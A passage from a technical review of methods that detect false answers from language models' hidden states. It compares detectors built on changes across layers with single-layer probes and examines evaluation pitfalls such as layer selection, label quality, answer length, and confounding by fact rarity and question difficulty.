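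### Restoring part of the state

A follow-up, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026), examines the downside of subtraction. On ARC-Challenge, a probe on layer 14 gave the correct option the highest score for 68.6% of questions, while the LSTM on updates did so for 62.2%. However, the probe's input also contained more information about the answer's wording. A regression on the layer's state explained 8.6% of the variation in a numerical representation of the wording, compared with 0.7% for the LSTM's final memory.

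Comparing how much the state and the LSTM's memory reveal about the wording is somewhat unfair to the probe. The state has 4,096 coordinates and contains everything the probe could use, while the LSTM's memory has 256 and contains only what the trained LSTM kept. The probe's weighted sum is a single number, which would probably also reveal very little about the wording.

The follow-up's own detector adds two restricted views of the state to the LSTM. Both use six layers in the middle and later parts of the network and divide each state by its length. One reduces the last answer token to one of 128 learned codes, so it shows only roughly where the state lies. The other keeps eight numbers per layer for each answer token. The table gives the percentage of questions where each detector ranked the correct option first, averaged over eight reasoning benchmarks and three training sets:

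| Model | Probe on best validation layer | Updates only | Updates and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

When the probe's layer is chosen on validation data, the updates have a small advantage in Llama and none in the two larger models. Adding the states helps much more than using the updates does. Even when enlarged to 25.7 million parameters, the LSTM remained about ten points behind the combined detector, which has 5.1 million.

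The combined detector also transferred from reasoning questions to factual ones in Llama 3.1 8B. On three sets of texts where each wrong option changes a single fact, it chose the correct option 52%, 58% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The model's own average log probability per token, which needs no training and no hidden states, did better on all three, scoring 58%, 72% and 75%. The combined detector did better only on VitaminC, where the task is to check claims against a supplied passage, scoring 67% against 65%.

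### Compressing layers, tokens and coordinates together

ACT-ViT, a detector by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, borrows its design from image recognition and treats the grid of layers and tokens like an image, with each hidden state as a pixel. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) reran it in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*. In their setup, ACT-ViT reduces the grid to eight layers and twenty token positions by keeping the largest values, then classifies the result with a small transformer.

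Sharma and colleagues' own method, LOTUS, is more economical. It works on nine layers in the middle and later part of the network, and starts by eliminating the token dimension. For each layer and coordinate, it records the largest value across the answer's tokens, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same two percentiles of the update to the next layer. This gives three matrices, each with layers as rows and coordinates as columns. LOTUS then compresses each matrix X from both sides:

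G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

U_L combines the nine layers into five mixtures (four for the updates), and U_F combines thousands of coordinates into 64. LOTUS chooses both matrices to preserve as much of the variation in the training answers as possible, without using their labels. A random forest learns to classify each answer from the resulting 320 + 320 + 256 = 896 numbers. For Llama 3.1 8B, using two matrices per summary takes 1.3 million coefficients in total, whereas principal component analysis would take 52 million because it would compress layers and coordinates with a single large matrix.

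The experiments used ten generated answers per question. An answer counted as correct if it was close enough to a reference answer in wording or, according to a trained similarity score, in meaning. The table gives the AUROC of LOTUS followed by that of ACT-ViT:

| Model | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.793 / 0.791 | 0.878 / 0.854 | 0.917 / 0.928 | 0.879 / 0.828 |
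| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.854 / 0.830 | 0.892 / 0.891 | 0.847 / 0.878 | 0.825 / 0.794 |

LOTUS beats ACT-ViT in six of the eight cases, although two of those leads are negligible. ACT-ViT does better on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset, which suggests that less restrictive compression helps when there are enough labelled answers. Both beat HARP, a detector that uses only the last layer, in every case.

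Sharma and colleagues also show that splitting answers at random between training and test data can inflate results. If three-quarters of the answers are used for training, about 94% of questions will have answers in both sets, so the classifier can recognise the question instead of assessing the answer. Splitting the data this way raised the AUROC of LOTUS by 2 to 12 points and that of HARP by 4 to 13. The results in the table come from splits that keep all answers to a question in the same set.

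A detector trained on one model can also work on another. Sharma and colleagues ran both models on the same answers and, again without labels, fitted a linear map from one model's 896 numbers to the other's. The transferred detector scored 2 to 6 points below one trained on the target model. Without the map, its AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.64.

### Ranking supplied answers and judging generated ones

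Truth as a Trajectory and its follow-up rank supplied answer options, while CLAP and LOTUS judge answers that the model wrote. A detector can rank options well but still judge individual answers poorly. Suppose it gives validity scores of 0.3 to the correct answer and 0.2 to the false answer for one question, and 0.9 and 0.8 for another. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its selection accuracy is 100%. But the false answer with 0.8 scores higher than the correct one with 0.3, so the AUROC over all four answers is only 0.75. With larger differences between questions, the AUROC could approach 0.5. In actual use there is usually only one answer to judge, so the same threshold has to work across questions.

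A detector can also have a high overall AUROC despite giving every answer to a question the same score, if it recognises questions that the model usually gets wrong. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test as well, which compared right answers only with wrong answers to the same question. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5 7B, HARP's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.68 under this test, and LOTUS's fell from 0.88 to 0.82. On TyDiQA with the same model, LOTUS's AUROC stayed at 0.88.

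The length or wording of a supplied answer can also reveal whether it is correct. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* left out HaluEval and TriviaQA because choosing the shorter answer was right 95.9% of the time on HaluEval and 88.8% on TriviaQA. In HaluEval, people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the false ones. A classifier that only counted the words in each answer told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.966. All of ICR Probe's and TriLens's results on HaluEval are lower, although the selection of examples may have differed. Their scores on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that they detect falsehood.

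A model assigns fairly high probability to the false answers it generates, but it may assign low probability to every token of a false answer supplied to it. A classifier trained on supplied options could learn to detect these low probabilities and then miss the model's own confident errors. Damirchi and colleagues leave tests on self-generated reasoning to future work.

### Whether the changes across layers carry the signal

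A classifier trained on many layers has access to all the information that a probe on any one of them could use. Suppose obscure names produce a recognisable feature in the hidden state from layer 10 onwards, and the model is often wrong about them. A trajectory classifier could then reach a high AUROC from that feature alone, even if the hidden state changed just as steadily across layers for wrong answers as for right ones.

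Several of Sharma and colleagues' results suggest that most of their classifier's accuracy comes from static features. In six of eight cases, the classifier did worse with only the percentiles of the updates than with the same percentiles of the states. Both exceptions were on TruthfulQA. They also replaced the matrix of nine layers with the best single layer or with the average of all nine, while keeping the number of features the same, and the AUROC stayed close to that of LOTUS. Averaging removes both the order of the layers and the differences between them, so a detector that needed either should have failed. In Qwen2.5 7B, even the starting embeddings, which no layer has processed, gave an AUROC of 0.82 on TruthfulQA, so the words of the answer were evidently informative by themselves.

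Damirchi and colleagues provide the best evidence that the order of the updates matters. They replaced the LSTM with a network that processes each update separately and averages the results, so its output doesn't depend on their order. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell from 79.3% to 73.2% after training on ARC-Challenge, from 76.3% to 72.8% after training on ARC-Easy, and from 76.8% to 72.7% after training on OpenBookQA. But the new network ignores token order as well as layer order and is less flexible than an LSTM, and either difference could explain the drop.

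Keeping the LSTM and shuffling only the layers within each token would separate these explanations, though the result would depend on the shuffling method. If every answer gets the same new order, no information is lost, and a network like ICR Probe's could learn the same function with its weights rearranged. If each answer gets its own random order, a vector's position no longer shows which layer it came from. Accuracy might then fall only because a static feature is useful at layer 15 and misleading at layer 30. The classifier might also recover the original order, because the norms of hidden states tend to increase with depth.

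A cleaner test would break the connection between layers while keeping them in order. One could replace each training answer with a mixture that takes its layer 1 hidden states from one answer, its layer 2 hidden states from another and so on, using only answers with the same label and first token. Each layer would remain as informative as before, but the sequence would no longer come from a single answer. The classifier should train on these mixtures but be tested on intact answers. Testing it on mixtures would make the task too easy, because each layer would supply independent evidence about the label.

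If this classifier did as well as one trained on real trajectories, the relations between layers would be unnecessary. If it did worse, they would matter, but they might still have nothing to do with instability. For example, a classifier could compare two layers to cancel out a feature of the question that affects both. Establishing a link with instability would also require showing that, among answers with similar output distributions, the classifier's risk score rises with a direct measure of instability, such as late divergence.

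## Comparison with single-layer probes

Tracking how a model's predictions change across layers isn't worth the extra work if a probe on a single layer detects false answers just as well, even when the changes do differ between right and wrong answers. Researchers who build detectors from these changes often report a clear lead over such a probe, but the size of the lead depends partly on how well they built the probe.

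### The standard baseline

Several studies of cross-layer detection used SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) as their baseline. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) designed it in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* to estimate whether a statement is true from a model's hidden state as the model processes or generates the statement. The classifier is a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell trained it for five passes over the data without tuning its settings, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025). They tried layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, which both have 32 layers, and always tested on a topic that was absent from the training statements.

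A later detector can beat SAPLMA just because it uses a different classifier. SAPLMA's network has about 1.09 million weights when it takes 4,096 inputs, while the network in TriLens takes 96 entropies and has about 23,000 weights. A training set of several thousand answers may be too small for SAPLMA's network, and five passes without tuning may be too few.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, compared classifiers on the same hidden states from Qwen2.5 7B. On multiple-choice questions, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.829, while a network with SAPLMA's layer widths had 0.783, even though they had tuned how long the network trained. A trajectory detector could therefore score 0.046 higher than SAPLMA on such data and still be no better than a linear probe on the same layer.

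### Choosing the layer

A fair comparison uses the probe's best layer, chosen on validation data separate from the training and test data. Using a fixed layer, such as the last, can understate the probe's performance, while choosing the layer with the best test score overstates it. Suppose every layer has a true AUROC of 0.8, and the test set contains 200 right and 200 wrong answers. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.022. If these errors were independent across 32 layers, the best measured value would be about 0.046 too high on average. The errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same answers, but even with a correlation of 0.8 the excess would be about 0.02, which is as large as some of the gains that trajectory classifiers achieve.

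Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, show how much the layer matters. They trained the same small neural network on the last answer token at each layer and compared several rules for choosing the layer. The models wrote the answers themselves, and another language model judged every answer that did not match the reference exactly. The table gives the average AUROC over five question-answering datasets for four of the rules:

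| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most consistent training gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 |
| Highest effective rank | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| First peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 |

The choice of layer alone changes the average by 12 points in Llama and 11 in Mistral. On TriviaQA, the difference in Llama reaches 23 points.

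The last rule, which Wang and colleagues propose, chooses the layer without labels. At each layer, it estimates how many dimensions the hidden states of different answers effectively occupy. For each state, it finds the distances to the two nearest other states and divides the larger by the smaller. In a space with d dimensions, the average logarithm of this ratio is 1/d, so an average of 0.05 implies 20 dimensions. The estimate tends to peak in the middle of the network and again near the output. The rule chooses the layer at the first peak, unless the estimate soon rises above that peak.

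On question answering, this rule has almost no advantage over plain validation loss, but on two summarisation datasets it does better by about 2 points in Llama and 6 in Mistral. In Wang and colleagues' timings, training and validating probes on all 32 layers took about 30 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for their rule, although they describe evaluating every layer as impractical. A trajectory study that has already stored every hidden state could easily do the same.

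Some differences in performance between probes on neighbouring layers probably reflect unstable training rather than information in the states. When Wang and colleagues trained linear probes around their selected layer, the AUROC on PsiLoQA (a question-answering dataset) was 0.885 at that layer, 0.792 at the next and 0.856 at the one after. It is unlikely that one layer removed so much information and the next restored it. A probe trained once on a single layer is therefore an unreliable baseline. A classifier that combines many layers can average out some of this noise without using any information about how the states change between layers.

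### Matching the tokens, classifiers and labels

The choice of token can matter even more. When Wang and colleagues switched from the last generated token to the last token of the first sentence, the average AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.875 in Llama and from 0.853 to 0.869 in Mistral. Llama often kept writing after it had answered, up to the limit of 30 tokens. In one case it placed a radio station in the Ozark Mountains and then repeated the claim until the text broke off. A probe on the final token would have to classify the answer from the middle of this repetition. A trajectory detector that averages over all tokens could easily outperform that probe for a reason unrelated to its use of multiple layers.

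Both detectors should also use the same kind of classifier and the same labelled answers. A classifier trained on thousands of labels usually has an advantage over perplexity or semantic entropy, which need none. To show that hidden states contain more information than the output, researchers have to train a classifier on output features too.

### Combining all layers

CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues compared probing one layer with probing all layers in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023). They had Llama 2 13B write news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions from supplied source material. Three annotators marked each response, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two considered it unsupported by the source, even if it was true.

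They trained a probe after every attention and feed-forward step, 80 in all. To judge a whole response, each probe took a weighted average of the states of all its tokens, with learned weights. The single-layer result comes from the probe that did best on validation data. An ensemble then combined the probabilities p_j from all the probes:

risk = σ(Σ β_j p_j)

The function σ converts the sum into a probability, and the weights β_j come from logistic regression. Since a weight can be negative, the ensemble could respond to a change between layers, for example by giving a higher risk when a late probe predicts an error and an early one does not.

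The table gives F1 scores for detecting responses with at least one hallucination:

| Detector | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flagging at the best rate | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Output log probability | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Best single layer | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| All layers | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Combining all layers adds only 0.01 to 0.02 over a single-layer probe, a gain that CH-Wang and colleagues report is not statistically significant. Both detectors used the same labels, tokens and type of probe, so neither had an obvious disadvantage. However, the ensemble uses only the probes' probabilities, and a classifier that uses the hidden states directly might find relations between layers that the ensemble misses. The result also may not apply to facts that a model recalls from memory, because the errors tested were departures from a text in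 the prompt.

CH-Wang and colleagues also ran the responses through the 7B and 70B versions of Llama 2, neither of which had generated them, and trained probes on the two models' hidden states. Detection was not significantly different from that of probes trained on the generating model's states. The probes may mostly detect whether a response matches its source, because a signal that came mainly from uncertainty during generation should have been weaker in a model that only processed the finished response.

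### A strong single layer on factual questions

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a single-layer detector on recalled facts. The detector reads the hidden states of the question, and optionally the answer, at one intermediate layer. It does not compare layers, although the paper's full title refers to representational inconsistencies. A small transformer combines these states across tokens and estimates whether the answer is correct. GPT-4o labeled the training and test data by comparing each generated answer with a reference.

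In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the AUROC on WebQuestions (a set of questions about people, places and other entities) peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 and declined towards the output. The best layer was around 14 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on all four datasets:

| Detector | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.741 | 0.807 |
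| DRIFT, question only | 0.873 | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.840 |
| DRIFT, question and answer | 0.940 | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.877 |

Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best-performing layer for each combination of model, dataset and method, without describing a separate validation set for choosing it, so their figures may be slightly too high. They also did not test a trajectory classifier, so their results provide a baseline for one but do not show whether it would do better.

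The question-only version makes its estimate before the model has written anything, yet it does better than semantic entropy, which needs several complete answers. This is particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that detection depends on how an answer develops. Adding the answer improves detection by 4 to 7 points. The detector's design also affected results on TriviaQA, where different ways of combining the question's tokens changed the AUROC by up to 2.3 points, and replacing the better of the simple networks with a transformer added 0.8 points.

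### What hidden states add to the output

Li and colleagues asked how much adding a hidden state improves a detector that already makes good use of the output. Their output-based detector used five groups of features: the answer itself, its surface form (such as length), its text, signals from generation, and the prompt. The generation signals included token probabilities, entropy and agreement among repeated answers. They trained a logistic regression on each group to produce a risk score, and another to combine the five scores.

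They then trained the combining step again with a sixth score, from a classifier on one hidden layer, and measured

gain = AUROC(output + hidden state) − AUROC(output)

The combining step was trained on scores from classifiers that had not seen the answers they were scoring, so a classifier that had memorised its training data would not look more reliable than it was. Li and colleagues fixed the layer in advance at 70% of the network's depth, which in Qwen2.5 7B is layer 20, close to where DRIFT did best.

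In the open-ended task, the models had to recall identifiers from two catalogues of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses. A response counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist, so a real but irrelevant identifier counted as correct. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Model and task | Output | Hidden state | Both | Gain |
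|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The confidence intervals of all four gains exclude zero. Llama often explained its choice on the multiple-choice task, and its gain there fell to 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the full response to the output features. In the open-ended task, Qwen's gain rose to 0.004 when they changed the hidden-state classifier to judge a separate statement about each identifier.

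The open-ended task left little room for improvement, since a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. This was partly because the same identifiers could appear in both training and test responses, so the classifier could memorise which ones Qwen tends to invent.

Relative to the room for improvement, adding the hidden state helped about equally on both tasks. In the open-ended task, it reduced the share of wrongly ranked pairs (1 − AUROC) by about 14% in both models. In multiple choice, the reduction was about 16% in Qwen and 17% in Llama with the full response included. An AUROC gain of 0.004 can therefore be a moderate improvement when AUROC is already close to 1.

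A weak baseline exaggerates the benefit of adding hidden states. When the generation signals were removed in Qwen's multiple-choice test, the AUROC of the output features fell to 0.568, and the gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. The choice of classifier also mattered. On the same questions, the network with SAPLMA's layer widths gained only 0.0045, with a confidence interval that included zero.

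These experiments did not include a trajectory, but the same design could test one:

gain = AUROC(output + best layer + trajectory) − AUROC(output + best layer)

Measuring how much a trajectory classifier improves on the probe and the output combined would show whether depth adds any information. A trajectory classifier that merely beats the probe might still repeat information that the probe and the output provide together.

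### Supplied answers under teacher forcing

Many tests use teacher forcing with answers that a person or another model wrote. At the end of the question, the hidden states are then identical for a right and a wrong answer to the same question, because they depend only on the text up to that point. Entropy and divergence between layers are therefore identical too. If a dataset contains one right and one wrong answer to every question, these measures have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at that position.

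A successful detector must therefore use the probability of the supplied tokens, or the hidden states after the model has started reading them. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 as the capital of Australia and "Auckland" a probability of 0.001. The surprisal is 0.36 for "Canberra" and 6.9 for "Auckland", so a detector can easily separate the two when they are supplied. But a model that writes its own answer by always picking the most probable token would never write "Auckland" here. It writes a false answer only when that answer ranks first, possibly also with a probability of 0.70, so surprisal no longer separates false answers from true ones.

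CH-Wang and colleagues tested the difference by training and testing on both natural and synthetic hallucinations. Natural ones came from the model's own responses. For the synthetic ones, people had edited existing news summaries to introduce errors, while in the other two tasks the researchers changed the source material so that an existing response no longer matched it. The table gives F1 scores for the ensemble:

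| Training data | Test data | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Synthetic | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Synthetic | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The highest score in each task comes from training and testing on synthetic errors. On restaurant descriptions, the detector trained on synthetic errors scores 0.99 on synthetic errors but 0.71 on natural ones, which is no better than random flagging. On news summaries, a detector that works reasonably well on the model's own errors misses nearly all the synthetic ones. Separate annotation rules and a smaller synthetic training set may explain part of this difference.

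Tests on supplied answers are therefore weaker evidence for any detector that reads hidden states. TriLens beat SAPLMA in most of these tests, but their ranking could differ on answers the models write themselves.

### Automatic labels and answer length

Testing on generated answers requires someone to label them, and researchers usually automate this. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, in the same order. If a reference with r words appears in full within an answer of n words, the score is

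ROUGE-L = 2r / (n + r)

Many studies count answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinations. The answer "The capital of France is Paris" has six words, and with the reference "Paris" it scores 2/7 = 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination. "Jack Nicholson" scores 0.5 against the reference "Jack Lemmon" and counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares this ROUGE-L rule and an automatic judge, GPT-4o mini, with human labels on 200 answers from Mistral 7B. Each method caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. People agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's flags, compared with 74% of the judge's. The selection of answers took account of disagreements between the two methods, so both are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

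The labels can change which detector looks best. For Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's. The study reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score. The drop is 31% of the original score. A score based on the effective rank of hidden states fell from 0.925 to 0.678. But for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

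Length explains part of this, since longer answers tend to get lower ROUGE-L scores even when they are correct. In one experiment, repeating the sentences of Mistral's answers four times raised an AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964 without adding any information. Length is also related to error under the judge's labels. Averaged over three datasets, the number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.671 in Llama and 0.693 in Mistral. The effective-rank score was hardly better, at 0.678 and 0.697.

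*The Illusion of Progress* covers only detectors that need no training. A trained classifier might be affected more, because it learns whatever predicts the labels. Suresh and colleagues used a word-overlap rule with the same threshold for two of their datasets, so both CLAP and its single-layer baselines could have learned to recognise long answers.

Random labelling errors are less harmful to a comparison. If a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really wrong, and a share b of those labelled right are also wrong, then

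measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as 0.78, and the AUROCs of all other detectors move towards 0.5 by the same factor, so their order stays the same. Labelling errors that depend on length can reverse the order, because some detectors respond to length more than others. A comparison should therefore include length as a baseline and, ideally, a manual check of some of the automatic labels.

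### How the published comparisons measure up

The table shows the conditions for seven comparisons between several layers and one. A dash means that the point is unclear.

| Comparison | Layer chosen on validation data | Same classifier | Model's own answers | Output baseline | Advantage of several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Log probability | 0.01 to 0.02 F1 |
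| Suresh and colleagues, transfer | Yes | No | Yes | Entropy | −1.6% to 3.6% AUROC |
| Sharma and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | – | Close to zero |
| *Reasoning Errors*, updates only | Yes | No | No | Log probability | −2.5 to 2.7 points of accuracy |
| *Reasoning Errors*, updates and states | Yes | No | No | Log probability | 8.1 to 13.5 points of accuracy |
| Damirchi and colleagues | No | No | No | Model's own choice | 0.8 to 11.7 points of accuracy |
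| Yang and colleagues against SAPLMA | – | No | No | Entropy, perplexity | −0.02 to 0.21 AUROC |

The large advantages over single-layer probes all come from tests on supplied answers and from comparisons between different kinds or sizes of classifier. The advantage is small or absent on answers the models generated themselves. None of the studies includes a trained combination of output features as strong as the one Li and colleagues built.

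The combined detector in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* is the best evidence for using more than one layer, because it beat a probe on a properly chosen layer. But most of its lead came from the added hidden states, so the lead could reflect more static information rather than changes across layers. The detector also has not yet been tested on generated answers.

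### Cost and transfer

Using every layer can take a lot of computation if the detector decodes them. In Llama 2 7B, decoding one state with the output matrix takes about 131 million multiplications, so decoding 32 layers takes about 4.2 billion per token. The model's own pass takes roughly 6.6 billion. A detector that decodes three vectors per layer, as TriLens does, would need 12.6 billion, almost twice as many as generating the token. Newer models often have larger vocabularies, which further increases the computation needed for decoding. Restricting the detector to a few tokens would avoid most of this computation.

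A probe needs far less computation. SAPLMA's network takes about 1.1 million multiplications per state, less than 0.02% of the model's forward pass. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that DRIFT uses under 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token. This figure fits their smallest networks, but their largest transformer has 30 million weights and would need about 0.4% for every token it reads. DRIFT's question-only version can still run alongside generation, so a system could send a risky question to a stronger model without waiting for an answer.

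Transfer to new data is a better argument for trajectories, because a probe can easily learn features that predict errors only in its training set. TriLens lost much less accuracy than SAPLMA when the training and test datasets differed. But single-layer detectors do not always transfer badly. Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed DRIFT at layer 19 of Qwen2.5 7B, trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 with the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer.

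All four of those datasets consist of questions with short factual or multiple-choice answers. CH-Wang and colleagues also tested their probes across more varied tasks. On news summaries, a detector trained on restaurant descriptions had an F1 score of 0.65, close to the 0.70 of one trained on the same amount of news data. But a detector trained on news summaries scored only 0.06 on restaurant descriptions. These detectors combined all layers, which did not by itself prevent them from failing on a new task.

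## Fact rarity and question difficulty as confounds

A language model makes more mistakes on facts that its training text rarely mentioned and on questions that take several steps to answer. If its predictions also change more across layers on these questions, a trajectory detector will flag many wrong answers even if it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to equally obscure or difficult questions. Rarity and difficulty would then be confounds, because they would affect both the detector's score and the error rate and so create a correlation between the two. A detector that beats a single-layer probe may still have this problem, because the trajectory may reflect a fact's rarity more clearly than one layer does.

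### An invented case

Suppose a model answers 500 questions about common facts and 500 about rare ones. It gets 10% of the common questions and 50% of the rare ones wrong. Its predictions are unstable on 20% of the common questions and 70% of the rare ones, but within each group, instability is just as frequent among correct answers as among wrong ones:

| Questions | Wrong, unstable | Wrong, stable | Correct, unstable | Correct, stable |
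|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 40 | 90 | 360 |
| Rare | 175 | 75 | 175 | 75 |
| Total | 185 | 115 | 265 | 435 |

Overall, 62% of the wrong answers are unstable (185 of 300), compared with 38% of the correct ones (265 of 700). A detector that only outputs "stable" or "unstable" therefore has an overall AUROC of 0.62 (0.5 plus half the difference between these shares), but its AUROC within either group is exactly 0.5.

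The gain comes from comparisons between the groups. An AUROC compares every wrong answer with every correct one, which makes 210,000 pairs here. In 54% of them, the wrong answer concerns a rare fact and the correct answer a common one. The detector scores 0.75 on these pairs. It scores 0.25 on the opposite combination, which makes up only 6% of the pairs. In the remaining 40%, both answers come from the same group.

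Rarity itself would be a better detector than instability. Flagging every rare question gives an AUROC of 0.74, and adding instability would not help, because it carries no information about errors once rarity is known. On a test set of only rare facts, the instability detector would do no better than chance.

### How much the question gives away

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well the question alone predicts an error. They used a small sentence encoder, with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a vector, then trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. Although the encoder receives nothing from Llama, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

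A question can help predict whether the model's answer will be labelled a hallucination, for several reasons. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the topic predicts errors. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Some reference answers are also incomplete. If a dataset lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, another correct answer counts as a hallucination, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete reference answers.

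Seo and colleagues then divided two of the datasets so that the training and test questions came from different domains. ParaRel has short factual answers and Explain has long ones. The table compares the AUROC of the question encoder with that of a probe on Llama's hidden state just before the answer:

| Dataset and split | Question encoder | Probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, original | 0.826 | 0.888 |
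| ParaRel, separate domains | 0.576 | 0.703 |
| Explain, original | 0.694 | 0.847 |
| Explain, separate domains | 0.619 | 0.686 |

Seo and colleagues treat the difference between the two columns as the part of the score that depends on Llama's internal knowledge. On ParaRel, this difference rises from 0.06 to 0.13 once the domains are separate, but the encoder's score also falls from 0.83 to 0.58, which leaves more room for improvement. The probe ranks 35% fewer pairs wrongly than the encoder with the original split and 30% fewer with separate domains, a similar reduction. On Explain, the reduction falls from 50% to 17%.

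Separating the domains also forces the probe to work on unfamiliar topics, so some of the drop may come from poor transfer instead of the loss of a shortcut. Llama's output confidence, a single value that can't encode much about the topic, held up better on ParaRel. When the prompt told Llama to answer in one word, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 on the original split and 0.73 with separate domains, slightly above the probe.

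These experiments did not test trajectories, but a classifier trained on every layer could use the same shortcuts. The shortcuts could also easily explain why Bhatnagar and colleagues' detector performed well when it read only the question. Datasets that supply one right and one wrong answer to every question avoid the problem, because the question alone then can't predict whether an answer is right, but they have the other weaknesses of supplied answers.

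### Difficulty raises revision in correct solutions

The clearest evidence that difficulty affects trajectories comes from text with no errors in it. Ying and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B official reference solutions to problems with known difficulty levels and measured R_l, the divergence between each layer's decoded prediction and the next, averaged over the solution's tokens. Two of the four benchmarks, StepGame and SpaRTUN, test spatial reasoning, and ProofWriter tests logical deduction. The table gives the rank correlation between difficulty and R_l in different parts of the 32-layer network:

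| Benchmark | Difficulty measure | Layers 12–19 | Layers 24–31 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Level, 1 to 5 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| ProofWriter | Proof depth, 1 to 5 | 0.33 | −0.45 | −0.18 |
| StepGame | Reasoning steps, 1 to 5 | 0.65 | −0.91 | −0.15 |
| SpaRTUN | Reasoning steps, 1 to 3 | 0.66 | −0.33 | 0.07 |

In the middle layers, harder problems caused more revision on all four benchmarks, although every solution was correct. A detector that treated this revision as a sign of hallucination would score correct solutions to hard problems as riskier than correct solutions to easy ones. In the last quarter of the network, harder problems caused less revision on three of the four benchmarks.

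Ying and colleagues focused on the middle layers because disrupting a response, without changing the problem, had increased revision in the layers near the output. Revision there can therefore reflect unusual text rather than a difficult problem. This matters most for tests that supply the answers, because a false answer may also be unnatural text for the model.

When the model processed only the problem statement, the correlation with difficulty was 0.36 on MATH-500, but 0.08 on SpaRTUN and −0.01 on ProofWriter. A control based on the question's wording, like the sentence encoder above, could therefore miss difficulty that affects the trajectory only while the model solves the problem.

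Part of the association comes from length, since harder problems have longer solutions. If E is the revision score, d the difficulty and n the number of tokens in the solution, the correlation between E and d at a given length is

ρ(E,d|n) = [ρ(E,d) − ρ(E,n) ρ(d,n)] / √{[1 − ρ(E,n)²][1 − ρ(d,n)²]}

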